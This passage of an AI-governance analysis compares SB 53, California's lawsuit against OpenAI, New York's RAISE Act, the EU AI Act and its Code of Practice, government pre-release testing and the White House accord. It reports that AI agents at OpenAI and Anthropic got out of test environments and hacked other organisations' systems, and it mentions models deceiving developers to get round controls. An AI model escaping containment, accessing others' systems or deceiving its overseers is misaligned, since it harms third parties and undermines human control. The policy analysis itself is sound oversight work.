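The duty to report incidents has a gap as well. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face attack. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute each part of that definition. A simpler rule would require a report whenever an agent leaves its test environment and enters someone else's system.

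Bonta's public nuisance and unfair competition claims over the attack rely on much older parts of state law. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reported that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments, and that the suit also seeks $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents that the state alleges as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, which would matter far less to OpenAI than the court order.

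A nuisance claim can reach further than SB 53 in one respect, because a court can consider whether the tests were unreasonably dangerous even if OpenAI followed all its own procedures. The case could also reveal evidence that the company has kept private. The state served a subpoena in September and alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, as The Vanguard USA reported. No court has tested the allegations, and a judgement could take years. By then the models involved will be obsolete.

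### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that bring it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish an annual report. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

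The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by forbidding large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule would have let the state challenge the release decision itself. The negotiated version dropped it, so New York, like California, will mainly check whether companies publish procedures, follow them and report what goes wrong. New York's advantage is its dedicated office, whose staff can compare companies' filings and learn which explanations to distrust.

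### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computing threshold, so the Commission may learn of a large training run before it ends.

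A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives companies a detailed way to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

The Code is unusually specific about who should be responsible for what inside a company:

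| Responsibility | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or an independent council |
| Managing the risks day to day | Heads of research or product |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | A chief risk officer who does not also run research or product development |
| Giving assurance that the system works | The head of internal audit or an outside assessor |

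The Code also asks boards to make sure that these people have enough staff, money, information and compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team could have cited such a rule in its disputes over chips. But the Code sets no minimum, so a regulator would have to show that an allocation was inappropriate for the level of risk.

Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The commitment covers scaling as well as release, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Each company must send the Commission's AI Office a report justifying its conclusion around the time it releases the model. It must also use independent evaluators unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

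The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of all the bodies that can examine a frontier lab, the Commission is in the best legal position to judge whether a decision was right and to act on that judgement.

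The size of the fine affects whether breaking the rules is profitable. Suppose a lab with revenue of $50 billion could save $500 million by skipping a pause. A $1 million fine would make almost no difference. A fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be $1.5 billion, so skipping the pause would lose money on average if the chance of receiving the full fine exceeded one in three. A lower chance might be enough to deter a company that also feared losing European customers, but the Commission would still have to discover the breach.

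Nobody yet knows how the Commission will use these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October The Next Web, citing Euronews, had reported that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models.

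Some lawyers think the Act does not cover such tests, because it exempts research, testing and development of a model before the company puts it on the market. But the Act also requires providers of the riskiest models to deal with systemic risks that may arise from "development" as well as from sale and use. The exemption is also harder to invoke for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released, than for the internal research model in the Hugging Face attack. If the lawyers are right, European law would require close scrutiny of a model when customers get it, but would not cover the tests in which its developer lost control of it.

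### Government testing before release

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute test some frontier models before release, by agreement with the companies. Both look at whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The UK institute also studies how easily people can defeat a model's safeguards and whether the model might evade human control.

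Outside evaluators sometimes see a model well before launch. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both governments' institutes and private testers, and had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. Early access gives the company time to fix a problem, but the testers have no say in whether training continues, and neither institute can block a release.

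The public sees only part of the results. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. But readers often have to rely on a short passage in the company's system card, and OpenAI said in the survey that it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant". Some secrecy is justified, since a full account of how a model helped to design a weapon would be dangerous. However, the institutes could publish what they tested, how long they had, whether they saw the final model, and whether they had advised against release, without revealing dangerous details.

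The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord set up no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as telling the companies to police themselves.

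The accord has had some effect, since both OpenAI and Anthropic cited it when they announced their embedded evaluators. It covers both training and deployment. But a company could choose a friendly auditor, give it a trivial assignment and claim to have kept its promise, and no one is responsible for disputing that claim.

### How much more should the law control?

The mechanisms differ most in how early they apply and whether anyone can use them to stop a lab:

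| Mechanism | What it can check | Stages it reaches | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Whether staff followed procedures, and whether risk decisions were right | Training, internal use and release | None |
| OpenAI's assessors | Whether particular safety claims are true | Mainly training and internal use | None |
| SB 53 | Whether procedures exist and the company follows them | Internal use and release | Only through a court |
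| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Only through a court |
| EU AI Act and Code | Procedures, compliance, and whether the risk is acceptable | Development to release, subject to the research exemption | Can restrict or withdraw a model in Europe |
| US and UK testing | Whether a model has certain dangerous abilities or weak safeguards | Usually shortly before release | None |
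| White House accord | Whether companies have set up the promised controls | Training and release | None |

Almost none of these outside checks cover research priorities. The closest is the Code's requirement to give risk staff enough compute. Embedded evaluators may learn how a lab divides its chips, but they have no mandate to object if alignment research gets 1 per cent of them.

One argument for more binding control is that labs now set the terms of their own evaluation. They choose their evaluators, negotiate the assignment, and decide which evidence is confidential. METR has criticised Anthropic under these conditions, and it accepts no payment for its assessments, although it uses access and computing credits from labs. A less confident evaluator might soften a finding to keep its access. Labs also have strong reasons to continue development if a rival would, and a law that applied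 to all of them would reduce that pressure.

The evaluators' own results strengthen the case. If the risk from Anthropic's models is low mainly because their abilities are limited, and those models are improving twice as fast as before, that reassurance is disappearing quickly. Nobody outside the company could make it wait until there were better grounds for thinking the risk is low.

Labs object most often on grounds of secrecy, and the objection has some force. Every person who can see a model's weights or training methods is another target for thieves. In August METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But this is a reason to arrange access carefully rather than refuse it. A government could let a few vetted people read the unredacted evidence on the lab's premises, and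 publish only their conclusions. Bank examiners have long worked in roughly this way.

Speed is harder to deal with. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. A regulator that needed three months for every review would become the main obstacle to new models, including safer ones. METR's November review appeared 16 weeks after the date of the July models it assessed, and Anthropic had already released newer ones by then. Regular assessments of the whole company would help, because reviewers who already know its systems and people can judge a new model faster. A regulator could also have the power to order a short delay when it sees a specific warning, with a deadline for giving its reasons, so that it would not need to approve every model.

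Few people have the expertise to do such work, and labs pay them very well. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so lack of money need not limit a respected evaluator. Governments, however, usually offer lower salaries and hire more slowly. A regulator without experts would probably check paperwork, since it is easier to see that a report is missing than that its argument is wrong. The EU's power to appoint outside experts partly solves this problem, as long as those experts do not depend on the lab for their next contract.

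This expertise also comes from a small, connected group of people. METR began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and it now assesses OpenAI while he sits on the Foundation's board. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that it is willing to be critical, and this connection does not make its findings biased. But a rule against owning shares is too narrow a test of independence because it misses such connections. Evaluators should also disclose former employers, close professional ties and any job offers from the labs they assess.

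Regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the body that regulates them, could make a binding law worse than no law. Large labs can afford lawyers and safety reports that a small competitor cannot, and they have the most influence over the law's wording. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in 2026, would have overridden significant parts of state law. According to thezvi, Calvin objected that it would also make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei defended the company's record, citing its support for SB 53 among other things. A government can reduce the risk of capture by limiting duties to the largest developers, as SB 53 does, and by letting states set stricter rules than the federal minimum.

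These objections are strongest against a regulator that chooses among research projects. Officials would know less than the researchers, and a minister with a favourite project could do as much damage as an executive with one. The objections are weaker against requiring labs to keep records of large training runs and important internal uses, and to show those records to an evaluator they did not select. The evaluator could also compare the compute used for safety work with what the company had promised, while the lab would still choose its own projects.
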